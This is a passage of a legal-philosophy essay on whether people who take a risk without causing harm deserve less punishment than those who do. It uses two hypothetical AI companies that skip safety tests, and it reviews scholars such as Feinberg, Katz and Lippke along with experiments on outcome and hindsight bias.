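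Opponents of the discount therefore also appeal to particular cases. Simons's review of Alexander and Ferzan's work describes one in which twenty people join a gang by each firing a rifle at the same victim. They know that only one rifle holds a live round, but not which. It seems pointless to find out who fired it just to punish that person more, and Simons finds the example powerful. But the twenty took part in the killing together, so all of them could be held responsible for the death, whereas B had no part in A's disaster. Alexander and Ferzan's other case, in which two children create the same risk but only one breaks a window, is closer to that of A and B.

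Alexander and Ferzan also ask why good luck does not lower blame if bad luck raises it. Suppose B's untested system harmed nobody and happened to cure a disease its makers had never thought about. Few people would say that this made B's leaders less reckless. Someone who thinks that A's victims make A more blameworthy has to explain why the people B cured do not make B less blameworthy.

### Arguments from blame, guilt and public opinion

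Feinberg examines several defences of the discount and finds most of them surprisingly bad. Wayne LaFave and Austin Scott wrote in a leading treatise on criminal law that there can be no crime without harm. Feinberg himself prominently defends the principle that the state should criminalize only harmful conduct, but he says it applies to kinds of conduct. Legislators may forbid shooting at people because it tends to kill them, and a court may then convict someone who shot and missed.

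Another defence, he thinks, confuses criminal law with tort law, under which people who wrongfully injure others must compensate them. Someone who kills two people is to blame for more than someone who kills one, and it is easy to conclude that he is also more to blame. Confusing the two claims is harmless in tort law, where the court adds up losses so that someone can pay for them. A customer who accidentally breaks a dish in a china shop owes the price of the dish, but nobody thinks that paying for it is a punishment.

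The philosopher Michael Zimmerman draws a similar distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A murderer and a failed murderer may be equally blameworthy, even though only the murderer is responsible for a death. Likewise, A's leaders are responsible for thousands of deaths, and A owes compensation that B does not, but this doesn't mean that A's leaders are worse people than B's or made a worse decision.

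George Fletcher, a criminal law scholar, bases his argument instead on the emotions that wrongdoers should feel. He thinks guilt is appropriate only when a person has done harm, and that a would-be killer who misses should feel shame. Feinberg responds by imagining a modern Othello who shoots at Desdemona in a jealous rage and just misses. He says that if this man has a normal conscience, he will certainly feel guilty a couple of hours later. Fletcher also says that guilt is a response to acts that rupture our relationships. Feinberg answers that if someone shot at his wife and missed, his relationship with that person would not survive.

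Fletcher's remaining argument is that most people think harm matters, and nearly all legal systems treat it as if it does. Feinberg replies that this confuses three questions: which rule is more rational, which rule more people accept, and which rule legislators should adopt. Public opinion is relevant to the third, since a democracy has good reasons not to force a rule on a resentful majority, but it does not show that the discount is rational.

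Kadish calls the discount irrational, comparing it to a rule that halved the punishment for crimes committed under a half-moon. He agrees with Adam Smith that we resent a failed wrongdoer less because we are relieved at the outcome, although the failed wrongdoer is just as much to blame. But Kadish is himself drawn to the intuition that a failed attempt deserves less punishment, and he admits that he cannot prove the basis of his own moral commitments. He also thinks that the law expresses a community's moral feelings as well as serving its purposes, so he advises reformers to be cautious.

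Kadish also rejects several attempts to show that the discount is fair. One is Lewis's suggestion that it works like a lottery that every offender enters on equal terms. Another, from Antony Duff, is that a court can use a lower sentence to tell the offender that things would have been worse if he had succeeded. Kadish doubts that anyone needs a lower sentence to understand this.

Michael Davis, another philosopher, proposes that punishment should cancel the unfair advantage an offender takes over everyone who obeys the law. He measures the advantage by imagining an auction of licences to commit crimes. A licence to commit murder would fetch more than a licence to try and fail, so murder deserves the heavier sentence. Kadish objects that people who read of a murder are upset, but not because the murderer got ahead of them. He accepts that the theory suits some crimes in which offenders and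 their victims compete, such as cheating in a bid for a contract. Skipping safety tests to release an AI system early is arguably a crime of this kind. But if the unfair advantage is the head start a company gains over its rivals, A and B gained the same one, so B gets no discount under this version of the theory.

### Culpability as the only measure

Alexander and Ferzan would rebuild all of criminal law around culpability. On their theory, what people deserve depends on the risks they believed they were imposing on others and their reasons for imposing them. The harm that follows makes no difference, and neither do risks they did not perceive. Ferzan and Alexander (2011) argue in *Results don't Matter* that choosing to risk harm to others for insufficient reasons is both necessary and sufficient for punishment. They would replace the many crimes in a modern code with this single one.

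Simons, who largely agrees with Alexander and Ferzan about results, applies their theory to a driver who takes a blind bend much too fast. If the driver just misses an oncoming car, he deserves the same punishment as if he had killed everyone in it. He would deserve that punishment even if the other lane had been empty. Alexander and Ferzan thus accept the implication that worried Justice Dubofsky in *Thomas*.

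The theory would also remove the need to prove that B's system could ever have killed anyone. If B's leaders believed there was a 1% chance of mass death and took that risk without an adequate reason, they would be culpable even if the system turned out to be harmless. Findlay Stark, by contrast, would normally require their belief in the danger to be reasonable.

A court would still have to decide whether B's reasons justified the risk. Simons objects that Alexander and Ferzan's model jury instruction gives no guidance on which reasons count. Jurors would have to decide for themselves how much medical progress would justify a 1% chance of killing thousands of people.

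Alexander and Ferzan hold that people become culpable only when they unleash a risk that they can no longer fully control. A man who has aimed a gun but not yet pulled the trigger can still stop himself, so he is not yet culpable for risking a death. A company that builds a dangerous AI system and keeps it locked away would likewise have done nothing criminal if its leaders were certain that it could not escape. If they thought there was even a small chance of escape, they would already be imposing a risk. A driver who is confident that he can stop in time is not culpable on this theory, even if his confidence is foolish, and neither is a developer who releases a system in the firm belief that it can always switch the system off.

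Andrew Ashworth (1988), in *Criminal Attempts and the Role of Resulting Harm Under the Code*, is less radical. He argues that people are no less culpable because luck or misjudgment kept them from carrying out their intentions, but he wants sentencing to distinguish complete from incomplete attempts. B did not attempt a crime, but the distinction also applies to its case. B went through with its release, so it has no claim to the leniency that a company might ask for if regulators had stopped its release the day before.

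Alec Walen (2010), in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, objects that Alexander and Ferzan's reasoning would excuse far more people than they admit. Alexander and Ferzan do not blame people for overlooking a risk, because nobody can decide, at the moment of acting, to notice what they have overlooked. But a callous person often believes that he cares enough about others, and he cannot decide at that moment to drop the belief either. So if people who overlook a risk are excused, such callous people should be too. Alexander and Ferzan answer that people are culpable for misjudging whether their reasons justify a risk, but not for getting the facts wrong. Walen points out that they admit to asserting this without argument.

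Leaders of AI companies may sincerely think a 1% chance of disaster is worth taking, or they may wrongly think there is no chance at all. Alexander and Ferzan would punish them for the first mistake but not the second.

Walen would accept outcome luck as part of life. An investor who loses money cannot demand a share of a luckier investor's profit, and Walen thinks people who choose to act wrongly must likewise answer for whatever harm results. But nobody thinks the unlucky investor deserves to suffer. He bears a loss because someone has to, which is a reason to make A compensate its victims but not, by itself, a reason to punish A more than B. Walen grants that his view makes criminal law resemble tort law. He also argues that heavier punishment vindicates the victims, and that argument does not depend on the comparison with investors.

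### Raising one penalty or lowering the other

Equal punishment can be harsh or lenient. If murderers serve forty years and attempted murderers ten, Feinberg says, legislators could give both groups forty years, ten, or twenty-five. He would accept any of these, because his argument requires only consistency. The choice depends on local conditions and on why the state punishes people.

Feinberg suggests replacing murder and attempted murder with a single crime, which he calls Wrongful Homicidal Behavior. It would cover killing, attempted killing and the blameworthy creation of an unreasonable risk of killing. Legislators could divide it into degrees according to the offender's motives or state of mind, but not according to whether anyone died.

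Schulhofer compares three schemes: severe penalties in every case, severe penalties only where harm occurs, and milder penalties in every case. He finds that the second scheme, which is the usual one, is in many cases worse than both of the others. He mostly doesn't choose between severe and mild penalties, but he would give reckless or negligent drivers who kill only the mild penalties for reckless driving, because juries and officials would resist long prison terms for drivers who had hurt nobody. He would also abolish felony murder. He thinks punishing by results is defensible in a few areas, including minor crimes such as simple assault.

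Kadish does not insist on heavier sentences for failed attempts either, and he thinks American punishments are already indefensibly high. Ashworth would deal with minor crimes through sanctions outside the criminal law. Under Alexander and Ferzan's theory, a speeding driver deserves the same punishment whether or not he kills someone. That does not necessarily require harsher sentences, because the theory alone does not set the length of the sentence, and the two drivers could be treated equally by punishing the one who killed less.

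Legislators could equalize the Model Penal Code's maximums for A and B at A's ten years, B's one year, or somewhere in between. Schulhofer's worry about juries may be weaker here, because most jurors drive but very few run AI companies. One year also looks too low under the critics' own principle that punishment should follow culpability. On that principle, punishment should rise with the size of the risk that people knowingly take, and the Code allows up to one year for recklessly endangering a single person.

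### What A and B deserve

The control argument implies that A and B deserve the same punishment, since only luck separated them. Under Feinberg's proposal, both would be guilty of Wrongful Homicidal Behavior in the same degree.

A's leaders would therefore deserve the same punishment after thousands of people had died as they did on the day of the release. If legislators had equalized the penalties at one year, a court could give them no more than that. The size of the possible disaster would still matter, but only as part of the risk that the leaders knew they were taking, so it would count equally against B. A prosecutor would also have no reason to wait for the outcome before deciding what sentence to seek.

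Critics of the discount disagree about a developer who skipped the same tests without noticing that the system might kill people. Alexander and Ferzan would acquit its leaders even if thousands died. They argue that nobody could obey an instruction to notice and remember everything that bears on the safety of others. They also think it is arbitrary to judge people by what a "reasonable person" would have known, because this imaginary person must know more than the defendant but less than everything. They would allow punishment for an earlier decision, such as cancelling a safety review, if the leaders realized at the time that it might lead them to overlook a serious danger.

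Walen replies with the example of a parent who leaves a small child in the bath to answer the door, without thinking that the child might drown. A reasonably attentive parent would have learned of the danger before the doorbell rang. His reply is even stronger for an AI company, which has months or years to investigate what its system might do. Mitchell Berman takes a middle position in *Negligence and Culpability*. He argues that people can be blameworthy for negligence, and others may reasonably blame them for it, even if they do not deserve punishment. Feinberg defines his single crime to include risks the offender was unaware of, so he would let a court convict the leaders, though perhaps in a lower degree than B's.

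## The argument that causing harm makes a wrong worse

Nearly every legal system applies the outcome discount, punishing failed attempts less than completed crimes, but even its supporters have struggled to justify it. Christopher (2004), in *Does Attempted Murder Deserve Greater Punishment than Murder?*, collects some of their admissions. George Fletcher wrote in 1988 that "we cannot adequately explain why harm matters", and a year later David Lewis found it hard to see why people who try and fail should be treated leniently. Several writers have since tried to justify the discount, but they disagree about whether an offender who causes no harm deserves less punishment, and about why the state may punish him at all.

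### Wrongdoing as a second ground for punishment

Michael Moore separates culpability from wrongdoing. People are culpable for what they intend, believe and choose, and they do wrong by what they bring about. In *The Independent Moral Significance of Wrongdoing* (1994), Moore argues that both affect desert. A culpable person deserves some punishment even if no harm results, and more if they cause a death. Someone who causes a death blamelessly deserves none. On this view, A's leaders deserve punishment for their gamble and more for the deaths, while B's leaders deserve punishment only for the gamble.

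So far this only restates the discount. Moore supports it partly with evidence from emotions, since people feel guiltier when they have killed someone than when they have taken the same risk and hurt nobody. But Richard Lippke points out in *Harm Matters* (2017) that people who injure others through no fault of their own are often plagued by guilt too. Moore agrees that they deserve no punishment, so the strength of someone's guilt cannot directly measure what they deserve. He could answer that guilt is a response to the wrong, and that the wrong affects punishment only if the person was also culpable. That is consistent, but a critic can accept that people care deeply about having caused harm and still deny that they deserve more punishment for it. In *Wrongdoing by Results*, a comment on Moore, John Gardner agrees that moral philosophers should take emotions more seriously but disputes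 Moore's view of when emotions are rational.

### Katz's poisoners

Leo Katz (2000), in *Why the Successful Assassin is More Wicked than the Unsuccessful One*, tries to answer Kadish without relying on feelings about luck. He cites surveys in which people blame successful wrongdoers more. But most people know that the law punishes failed crimes less, and Katz, like Moore, worries that this may influence what they think is fair. He compares such surveys to studying cooperation by surveying economics students who have already learned the theory.

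His argument compares three men who each poison five people, intending to kill them.

- Michael's victims all die.
- Larry regrets what he has done. The poison has ruined different organs in different victims, so he kills a bystander and uses the organs to save all five.
- Stephen's poison turns out to be too weak, and his victims survive. He decides that giving them a second dose would be too risky.

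Katz reasons that Stephen is less wicked than Larry, because both tried and failed to kill five people but Larry also murdered a bystander. Larry is less wicked than Michael, or at least no worse, because Larry committed one murder and five attempts while Michael committed five murders. It follows that Stephen is less wicked than Michael, although they differ only in the strength of the poison.

Larry Alexander objected to the comparison between Larry and Michael. Someone who thinks an attempt is as bad as a murder will count six murders against Larry and only five against Michael, so Katz seems to assume what he wants to prove. Katz responds by adding Larry Junior, who plans from the start to poison five people and then save them by killing a sixth. Larry Junior never intends more than one death, so even a critic of the discount should think him better than Michael. Larry does exactly what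 Larry Junior does but decides later to save the five by killing the sixth. Katz imagines both men wavering, with Larry Junior making up his mind seconds before he gives the poison and Larry seconds after. He doubts that a few seconds could make a large moral difference.

Critics should resist this step, because a man who is still undecided when he gives the poison does not yet firmly intend to kill, whereas the Larry whom Katz compares with Stephen did. For Alexander and Ferzan, a man who poisons five people intending to kill them is already culpable for that choice, and regretting it seconds later does not remove his culpability. Katz would reply that giving the poison is one step in a long process. The victims die only if the poisoner then fails to save them, and Katz thinks that blame rises gradually throughout. But critics have a reason to expect a sudden jump in blame when the poisoner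 gives the poison, since that is when he puts five lives at risk.

Katz also considers whether these comparisons can be chained together. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that A can be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C. Making pain slightly milder but twice as long seems to make it worse each time. But if we start with weeks of torture and repeat this change enough times, the victim has only a hangnail for an extremely long time, which is surely not worse than the torture. If blame worked like this, Stephen might not be better than Michael. Katz answers that giving up consistent rankings of blame would be far more radical than accepting outcome luck, because courts could no longer make punishment proportionate.

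The argument is also hard to apply to A and B, because Katz's poisoners intend to kill and A's leaders did not. Someone who recklessly endangered five people while planning to save them by killing a sixth would still intend one murder, and it is far from obvious that he would be better than people who were only reckless.

Paul Robinson, another defender of the discount, complained that Katz's examples were bizarre and that Katz still relied on moral intuition. Christopher therefore uses a real case, *State v. Smith*, which an Indiana court decided in 1980. Smith stabbed his uncle twice in the chest, wept, threw down the knife and rushed him to hospital, where he recovered. Smith surely deserves less punishment than someone who stabs his uncle and leaves him to die, because of what Smith chose to do. Many American states require anyone who endangers another person to try to help, so the man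 who walks away commits a further wrong.

This justifies a discount only when the offender who caused no harm tried to prevent it and the one who caused harm did not. Sometimes it has the opposite effect. If A tried hard to shut its system down while B never monitored its own, critics of the discount would have to support punishing B more. Christopher thinks this makes their position less plausible, but they could accept it, since B behaved worse. If the two companies behaved alike after the release, the duty to help gives no reason to punish them differently.

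### Relief and leniency

Antony Duff justifies lower sentences for failed attempts by pointing to how people respond to the outcome. As Abdul Aziz explains, drawing on Duff's book about attempts, we react with shock and sorrow when someone has killed, but with relief when he tried and failed. The failed killer also has a chance to repent before anyone has died. Duff would have courts convey this through a "general discount for failure".

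Lippke objects that some offenders feel no relief. They are annoyed that they missed and plan to try again, and he does not see why they should get a shorter sentence for a feeling they lack. Duff could reply that the court is telling the offender how he *ought* to see what he did, so an offender who feels no relief needs to hear it even more. But this does not answer Kadish's doubt that the court needs to shorten the sentence to convey that message.

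B's leaders are more likely than a gunman who misses to feel relieved, because they never wanted anyone to die. But the gunman knows that he nearly killed someone, while B's leaders may conclude from the lack of harm that their system was safe all along. They could then mistake a lighter sentence for the court's agreement.

According to Lippke, Peter Westen thinks we feel more kindly towards people who have not harmed their victims, and that the state may act on this kindness as a matter of virtue. Westen credits the idea to Plato's *Laws*. He does not claim that failed offenders deserve less punishment, and on his view they have no right to a lower sentence. He can therefore accept the control argument's conclusion about desert and still support giving them one.

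One objection to his view is that it would treat equally deserving people unequally. Lippke suspects that the public would feel kindly towards only some failed offenders, depending on who they were and whom they had tried to kill. He raises a similar worry about any theory based on the public's emotions, which may reflect prejudices about race or class. Legislators could reduce the problem by writing the discount into law for everyone, though judges would still have room to vary the sentence. With or without such a law, if the public disliked AI companies and the court refused to be lenient, B could not complain that it was getting more than it deserved.

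### Punishment as an answer to the victim's loss

Lippke wants a justification that does not depend on anyone's feelings. He thinks punishment has two purposes, retribution and crime prevention. Retribution imposes a loss on the offender roughly proportional to the loss he caused. When an attempt fails and nobody is hurt, there is little or no loss to match, so the state punishes mainly to deter or restrain the offender. Lippke thinks this probably requires a shorter sentence than murder deserves.

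Lippke asks readers to imagine a country that executes murderers and people who tried to murder someone and failed. The intended victim of a failed attempt, unharmed, could watch the execution. He also compares a man who tries to kill and misses with one who means only to injure and leaves his victim disabled for life. If results do not matter, the man who missed should get the heavier sentence, because he intended the greater harm. Lippke finds that hard to accept.

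Critics say that Lippke's theory gives too little weight to culpability. Lippke answers that culpability alone cannot determine a sentence. He defines culpability as how much control a person exercised over the harm, so a deliberate thief is as culpable as a deliberate murderer. To explain why the murderer should be punished more, we have to mention the harm. But critics can mention the harm he *intended*, which is the same whether or not he succeeds. Lippke grants that in this sense a murderer and someone who tries to kill but fails are equally culpable beforehand, but he insists that punishment looks back at what a person actually did. A critic looking back would still see two people who did the same thing, so neither side has given the other much reason to change its view.

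Lippke also discusses a case much like that of A and B. It is a version of Alexander and Ferzan's rifle example in which the shooters act independently and each knows only that the rifle may hold a live round. If the police can tell who fired the fatal shot, Lippke thinks a prosecutor could reasonably charge that shooter with reckless homicide and the others with reckless endangerment. He compares the others to drunk drivers who luckily hit nobody. The state can warn people that the penalty will be higher if the harm occurs, and in his view those who take the risk anyway can hardly call it unfair.

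A warning makes the rule predictable, but a predictable rule can still be arbitrary. Kadish's half-moon rule would be no less arbitrary if legislators published the dates of half-moons in advance. Lippke accepts that a warning is not enough and relies on the claim that a victim's loss calls for a proportionate response.

That claim causes trouble for Lippke's own theory when nobody is hurt. He says that punishment should not exceed the harm done to victims or society, even if more would prevent crime. Taken strictly, this limit would rule out any substantial sentence for an attempt that hurt nobody, but he would punish such attempts and, it seems, imprison people for the most serious ones. Elsewhere he says that sentencing should start from the harm "done or risked". That standard would permit the punishment, but it is much closer to how his opponents measure a crime. The choice between the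 two standards matters greatly for B, which did no harm but risked mass death.

### The completed crime as the basic case

In *Closing the Gap*, Ripstein (2008) argues that the law forbids people to pursue their aims by certain means, such as killing a rival or using someone else's property, and that punishment upholds this prohibition when someone uses those means anyway. He does not try to show that people who cause harm are more wicked, and he denies that punishment is a tool for purposes such as deterring crime or making bad people suffer. He thinks luck in whether an attempt succeeds is a puzzle only for those who regard punishment as such a tool, because they have to explain why it should not be used equally on people who fail.

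On this account, the completed crime is the basic case in which the state may use force against an offender. A completed crime need not involve harm. A stranger who lets himself into your house, naps in your bed and leaves no trace has committed one. A person who attempts a crime has set out to put himself above the law but has not managed to do what it forbids. Ripstein regards the attempt as part of the completed crime, so it receives part of the punishment.

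Ripstein's argument faces a difficulty because the law can also forbid shooting at people, and a man who shoots and misses has broken that rule completely. Ripstein would answer that this rule derives from the more basic one against killing, just as a ban on carrying burglar's tools derives from the ban on burglary. But a derivative rule doesn't have to carry a lower penalty. Ripstein calls it "coherent (though not mandatory)" to treat attempts differently, so his argument allows a lower penalty for attempts without requiring it.

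Surprisingly, Ripstein's theory seems to give the state no reason to punish B's leaders if no law forbade the release. In a note about private lawsuits, he says that a careless act that injures nobody does not affect other people's rights at all, because they still have everything that was theirs. He contrasts this with an attempt, in which the offender sets out to defy the law. B's leaders were reckless rather than careless, but they did not set out to kill, so their release is not an incomplete killing either.

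Suppose instead that a law required the safety tests and B's leaders knowingly skipped them. Ripstein accepts that the state may make regulations, for example to protect public health, and punish people who wilfully break them. B would then have committed a complete crime, as A did, and would receive the full punishment for it, though A would also be punished for the deaths.

Yaffe argues in *Criminal Attempts* that forbidding an act also forbids trying to do it, which gives the state a more direct reason to punish people who fail. He calls this the Transfer Principle, and he concludes that every reason to punish an attempt is also a reason to punish the completed crime. A court may therefore never punish an attempt more than it would have punished the same attempt if it had succeeded. There may also be reasons to punish the completed crime that do not apply to the attempt.

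The Transfer Principle covers only attempts, so it does not show that the state may punish B. But the ceiling does seem to apply to B. If the companies behaved alike, any reason to punish B's leaders is also a reason to punish A's.

Brink (2013), in *First Acts, Last Acts, and Abandonment*, describes how Yaffe's earlier book defended lighter sentences for failed attempts by arguing that a failed offender deserves as much censure as a successful one, but that the state may give him a lower sanction. On this view, desert sets a range of acceptable sentences, and judges may use other considerations to choose within it. Brink doubts that censure and sanction can be separated so neatly. He also sees no obvious reason why deterrence, rehabilitation or the expression of a community's norms would favour a heavier sentence for the offender who succeeds.

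One of the aims Yaffe sets for judges counts against the discount. He says they should look for the lowest penalty that would have given the offender enough reason, by his own standards, to refrain if he had expected it. A's and B's leaders made the same choice with the same beliefs, so this penalty is the same for both. Yaffe also wants sentences to express solidarity with victims in their loss, which could justify a heavier sentence for A.

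### Deserving nothing, deserving less and escaping punishment

A defender of the discount might mean that people who cause no harm deserve no punishment, that they deserve less, or that the state may not punish them. Most of the writers, including Moore, Katz and Abdul Aziz, hold only that such people deserve less punishment. Abdul Aziz counts the actual harm as part of culpability. Duff also supports a lower sentence, but he clearly does not think that a failed murderer should go free.

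Westen and Yaffe defend lower sentences for failed offenders without claiming that these offenders deserve less condemnation. Lippke comes closest to saying that they deserve no retributive punishment, but he would let the state punish them to prevent crime. None of these writers thinks that the state must leave a failed murderer unpunished. Ripstein's theory might protect B from punishment, but only if no law had forbidden what B did.

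Someone can commit to the stronger claim about desert by accident. Brink mentions a theory on which desert is wrongdoing multiplied by culpability. If B's release counted as no wrongdoing because it hurt nobody, B's leaders would deserve no punishment, however culpable they were. Moore avoids this result because he thinks culpability deserves some punishment by itself. Others could avoid it by counting the creation of a serious risk as a wrong.

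### How much less for B

Most defenders of the discount would therefore punish B, but less than A. They say very little about how much less. Ripstein thinks an attempt should receive a fixed proportion of the punishment for the completed crime, but he explicitly leaves the proportion open. His theory would allow one half, which is the proportion in Canada's criminal code and in Singapore's default rule for the longest prison term, but it would equally allow nine-tenths or, as far as one can tell, one-tenth. Lippke wants a sentence long enough to condemn the attempt and strongly discourage it, so the length depends on facts about deterrence. Yaffe's ceiling would allow any reduction or none.

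Katz ranks offenders but doesn't say how much worse one is than another. If blame adds up, though, his example implies a minimum discount for attempts. Let *M* be the blame for a murder and *T* the blame for an attempted murder, and assume Larry gets no credit for relenting. Larry is less wicked than Michael only if 5*T* + *M* is less than 5*M*, so *T* must be less than four-fifths of *M*, a discount of more than a fifth. This figure depends on the number of victims, and with a hundred instead of five, a discount of just over 1% would be enough. Katz does not say that blame adds up, and he admits that some readers may doubt whether one murder and five attempts are better than five murders.

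None of these arguments explains why the Model Penal Code's maximum sentence for ordinary recklessness should fall by nine-tenths rather than by half when nobody dies.

It is also unclear whether the gap between A's and B's punishments should grow with the size of the disaster that B avoided. If A had killed ten people rather than ten thousand, Moore and Lippke would presumably say that its leaders deserved less punishment, which would narrow the gap. A larger disaster therefore seems to justify a larger gap, but only because it is a reason to punish A more. It does not justify punishing B less. Basing B's discount on relief would be dangerous, because people are most relieved when they escape the worst disasters. If the discount grew quickly enough with relief, a company that risked a million lives without harming anyone could get a lighter sentence than one that risked ten.

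A fixed proportion avoids this problem for most crimes. Suppose B's leaders always get half the sentence that A's leaders get. If A's leaders get ten years for the deaths, B's get five, and if A's get forty, B's get twenty. The gap grows from five years to twenty, but B's sentence also rises with the danger. The method stops working for the largest disasters, because A's leaders can serve at most the rest of their lives in prison, whether they kill a thousand people or a million. A court that kept raising B's sentence for larger risks would then have to narrow the gap.

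Defenders of the discount can also object, as its critics do, that the Code's one-year maximum for B stays the same however many lives B's leaders put at risk. Moore thinks culpability deserves punishment by itself, so he can hold that A deserves more punishment than B and still think one year is too little for B.

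## What experiments show about judging people by results

Critics and defenders of the outcome discount both appeal to common intuition, which psychologists have tested. In the usual experiment, participants read about someone who behaves badly, and the researchers vary whether anyone gets hurt. Participants' judgments depend heavily on whether the researchers ask about wrongness, blame or punishment, and on whether each participant sees one ending or both.

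### How ordinary people sentence failed crimes

Paul Robinson, who defends the discount, ran several sentencing studies with the psychologist John Darley. For *Objectivist vs. Subjectivist Views of Criminality* (1998), they asked 27 students and 21 adults eligible for jury service in a New Jersey town to sentence a man called John in a series of short cases. Each step on their scale roughly matched one grade of seriousness in an American criminal code. A 5 meant one year in prison, a 7 seven years, an 8 fifteen years and a 10 life.

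The average score was 10.10 when John shot and killed a prosecutor in revenge, and 8.38 when he shot and missed. In another pair of cases, he shot at a target knowing that people might be beyond it. The score was 7.15 when he killed someone and 5.28 when he killed nobody.

The average discount was therefore a little under two grades in both pairs, but participants agreed much less about the reckless shot. 90% gave a lower sentence for the shot that missed the prosecutor, but only 58% gave one for the reckless shot that killed nobody. The other 42% gave no discount, which surprised Robinson and Darley, since no jurisdiction punishes endangerment as severely as manslaughter. If none of that 42% gave a higher sentence when nobody died, the rest must have taken off more than three grades on average. These figures are rough because there were only 48 participants, but the reckless shot is the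 pair of cases that most resembles A and B.

An earlier book, *Justice, Liability, and Blame* by Robinson and Darley (1995), separates the danger a person creates from the harm that follows. In one scenario, a wife puts poison in her husband's breakfast, intending to kill him. The researchers varied how likely he was to eat it and how harmful the poison was. When the poison was deadly, the average sentence rose from about 18 years if he was unlikely to eat it to about 29 years if he was very likely to, and it was close to life if he died. When the poison could only cause stomach cramps, whether he got them made almost no difference to the sentence.

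The wife's intention was the same in every version, so the participants were punishing her partly for the real danger, whatever she believed about it. Alexander and Ferzan would count only the risk she thought she was imposing. But the experiment involved an intentional attempt to kill, and Robinson and Darley left it to later research to test whether people treat reckless risks the same way.

Some of the lighter sentences for failed attempts in Robinson and Darley's book may have little to do with luck. Participants gave about eleven years to a wife who shot at her husband and missed, compared with life if she killed him. Robinson and Darley suggest that some participants may have taken the miss as a sign that she was not fully resolved to kill. A locksmith caught while breaking into a safe got 1.8 years, and one who got away with the coins got 3.4, but the first man had not finished and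 might still have stopped.

### Wrongness, blame and a game with dice

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) tested whether people weigh results differently in different kinds of judgment. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether she believed the welding would burn her partner, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. He put each question to 160 people online. Each person read eight different stories, so nobody saw the same story with two endings.

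Whether harm occurred explained only 3% of the variation in how wrong people thought the behaviour was, but 22% of the variation in blame and 20% in punishment. What the person who acted believed explained more of the variation in all three, at 62% for wrongness, 50% for blame and 38% for punishment. Cushman concluded that people make moral judgments by two separate processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider the state of mind behind it. People rely mainly on the second process to judge wrongness, and on both to assign blame and punishment.

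Cushman also tested a strange prediction of this theory. Suppose Jenny tries to burn her partner with a piece of hot metal. Her partner lets go of it in time, but then picks up a different piece and is burned anyway. People thought Jenny deserved *less* blame and punishment than when nobody was burned. Cushman's explanation is that the burn leads people to look for its cause, and when they find that Jenny didn't cause it, they partly overlook what she tried to do. If the public reacted to AI developers in the same way, B might get a lighter punishment because A's system had caused a disaster. Neither side in the dispute over desert could defend that, since A's disaster doesn't make B's release any less reckless or harmful.

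People also punish by results when real money is at stake. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) had one player divide $10 by choosing one of three dice to roll. The first die gave the roller all the money on four of its six faces, the second usually produced an even split, and the third usually gave everything to the other player. Any die could produce any of these results, so a player could choose the second die and still end up with all the money by accident. The other player could then add up to $9 to the roller's winnings or take up to $9 away.

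A selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 compared with a fair one, but choosing the selfish die lowered it by only $1.47. Of the thirty people who responded, eleven considered only the result, fourteen considered both the result and the choice of die, and nobody considered the choice alone. (The other five gave the maximum reward every time.)

About half of the effect of a selfish result probably came from responders evening out the money rather than punishing the roller's conduct. When Cushman and colleagues ran a version in which the roller had no choice of die, responders still gave $2.17 less after a selfish result than after a fair one. The rest of the effect appeared only when the roller had some control. The responders had also lost the money themselves, so they resemble A's victims more than A's jury.

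### Seeing both endings

In a 1988 paper on how people evaluate decisions, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey named a similar pattern "outcome bias." Their participants rated a doctor's decision to operate as worse when the patient died, even though they knew the odds the doctor had faced. "Bias" is a fair word here, because the result cannot change how good the decision was. Critics and defenders of the discount disagree about whether punishing by results is also a bias.

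In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery used a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version the child drowns, and in the other he is still standing there when she returns. Among 196 Americans who each read one version, those who read about the drowning judged the mother more harshly, especially when asked how much punishment she deserved. Researchers can also show each person both endings to see whether they still judge them differently.

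Another 95 people read both versions. 89% judged the two mothers' behaviour equally wrong and 87% judged the mothers equally blameworthy, but only 64% gave them the same punishment. In a repeat of the experiment, a toymaker switches to a paint supplier with a history of lead contamination and does not test the paint. In one version three children die, and in the other the paint turns out to be free of lead. Of 320 people who read both versions, 83% blamed the two toymakers equally and 55% punished them equally.

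The toymaker resembles an AI developer that skips its safety tests, except that he believes the paint is safe, so he is negligent rather than reckless. Nobes et al. (2023) point out that most experiments in this field vary only the intention and the outcome, although negligence matters too. Robinson and Darley's participants also judged both endings, so the results for different states of mind can be compared.

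| Case | State of mind | Share who gave the same punishment whether or not someone died | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots at a prosecutor | Intends to kill | 10% | Robinson and Darley |
| Shoots at a target with people possibly beyond it | Reckless | 42% | Robinson and Darley |
| Uses untested paint on toys | Negligent | 55% | Kneer and Machery |
| Leaves a toddler beside a bath | Negligent | 64% | Kneer and Machery |

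People seem more willing to ignore the result when the person meant no harm. The Model Penal Code does the reverse, giving its largest discount for recklessness. But this comparison is suggestive at best, because the studies used different scales and kinds of participants, and someone who would punish neither mother counts as punishing them equally. Still, seeing both endings does not generally remove the discount, since nearly everyone kept it for the failed murder.

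### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more likely than it seemed beforehand. To test whether this explains part of the discount, Kneer and Machery gave 566 people one of two versions of the bath story and asked how probable an accident had been. Those who read that the child drowned put the probability at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he was unharmed. The first group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have realized the danger. The two groups did not differ significantly in their views of what she had actually known or believed.

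Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe another possible explanation, a "backwards inference" in which people work out what someone was thinking from how things turned out. Jurors who did this might decide that A's leaders had known about the danger and B's had not. Kneer and Machery found no sign of it in the bath story, where the result changed what people thought about the risk but not about the mother's state of mind.

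In the toymaker study, the result no longer had a significant effect on judgments of wrongness or blame once the researchers accounted for perceived risk and negligence, but it still had a strong effect on punishment. Hindsight bias may therefore explain most of why people blame the unlucky toymaker more, but only part of why they would punish him more. However, the analysis doesn't show whether higher risk estimates led to harsher judgments or the reverse. The participants answered the moral questions before they estimated the risk, and some may have raised their estimates to fit the judgments they had already made.

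Later experiments support the hindsight explanation. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) report ten preregistered studies. Harmful results again raised people's estimates of the risk, and with them their judgments of negligence and culpability. They also tested several ways to reduce the bias, some of which worked.

### Whether the intuition is evidence about desert

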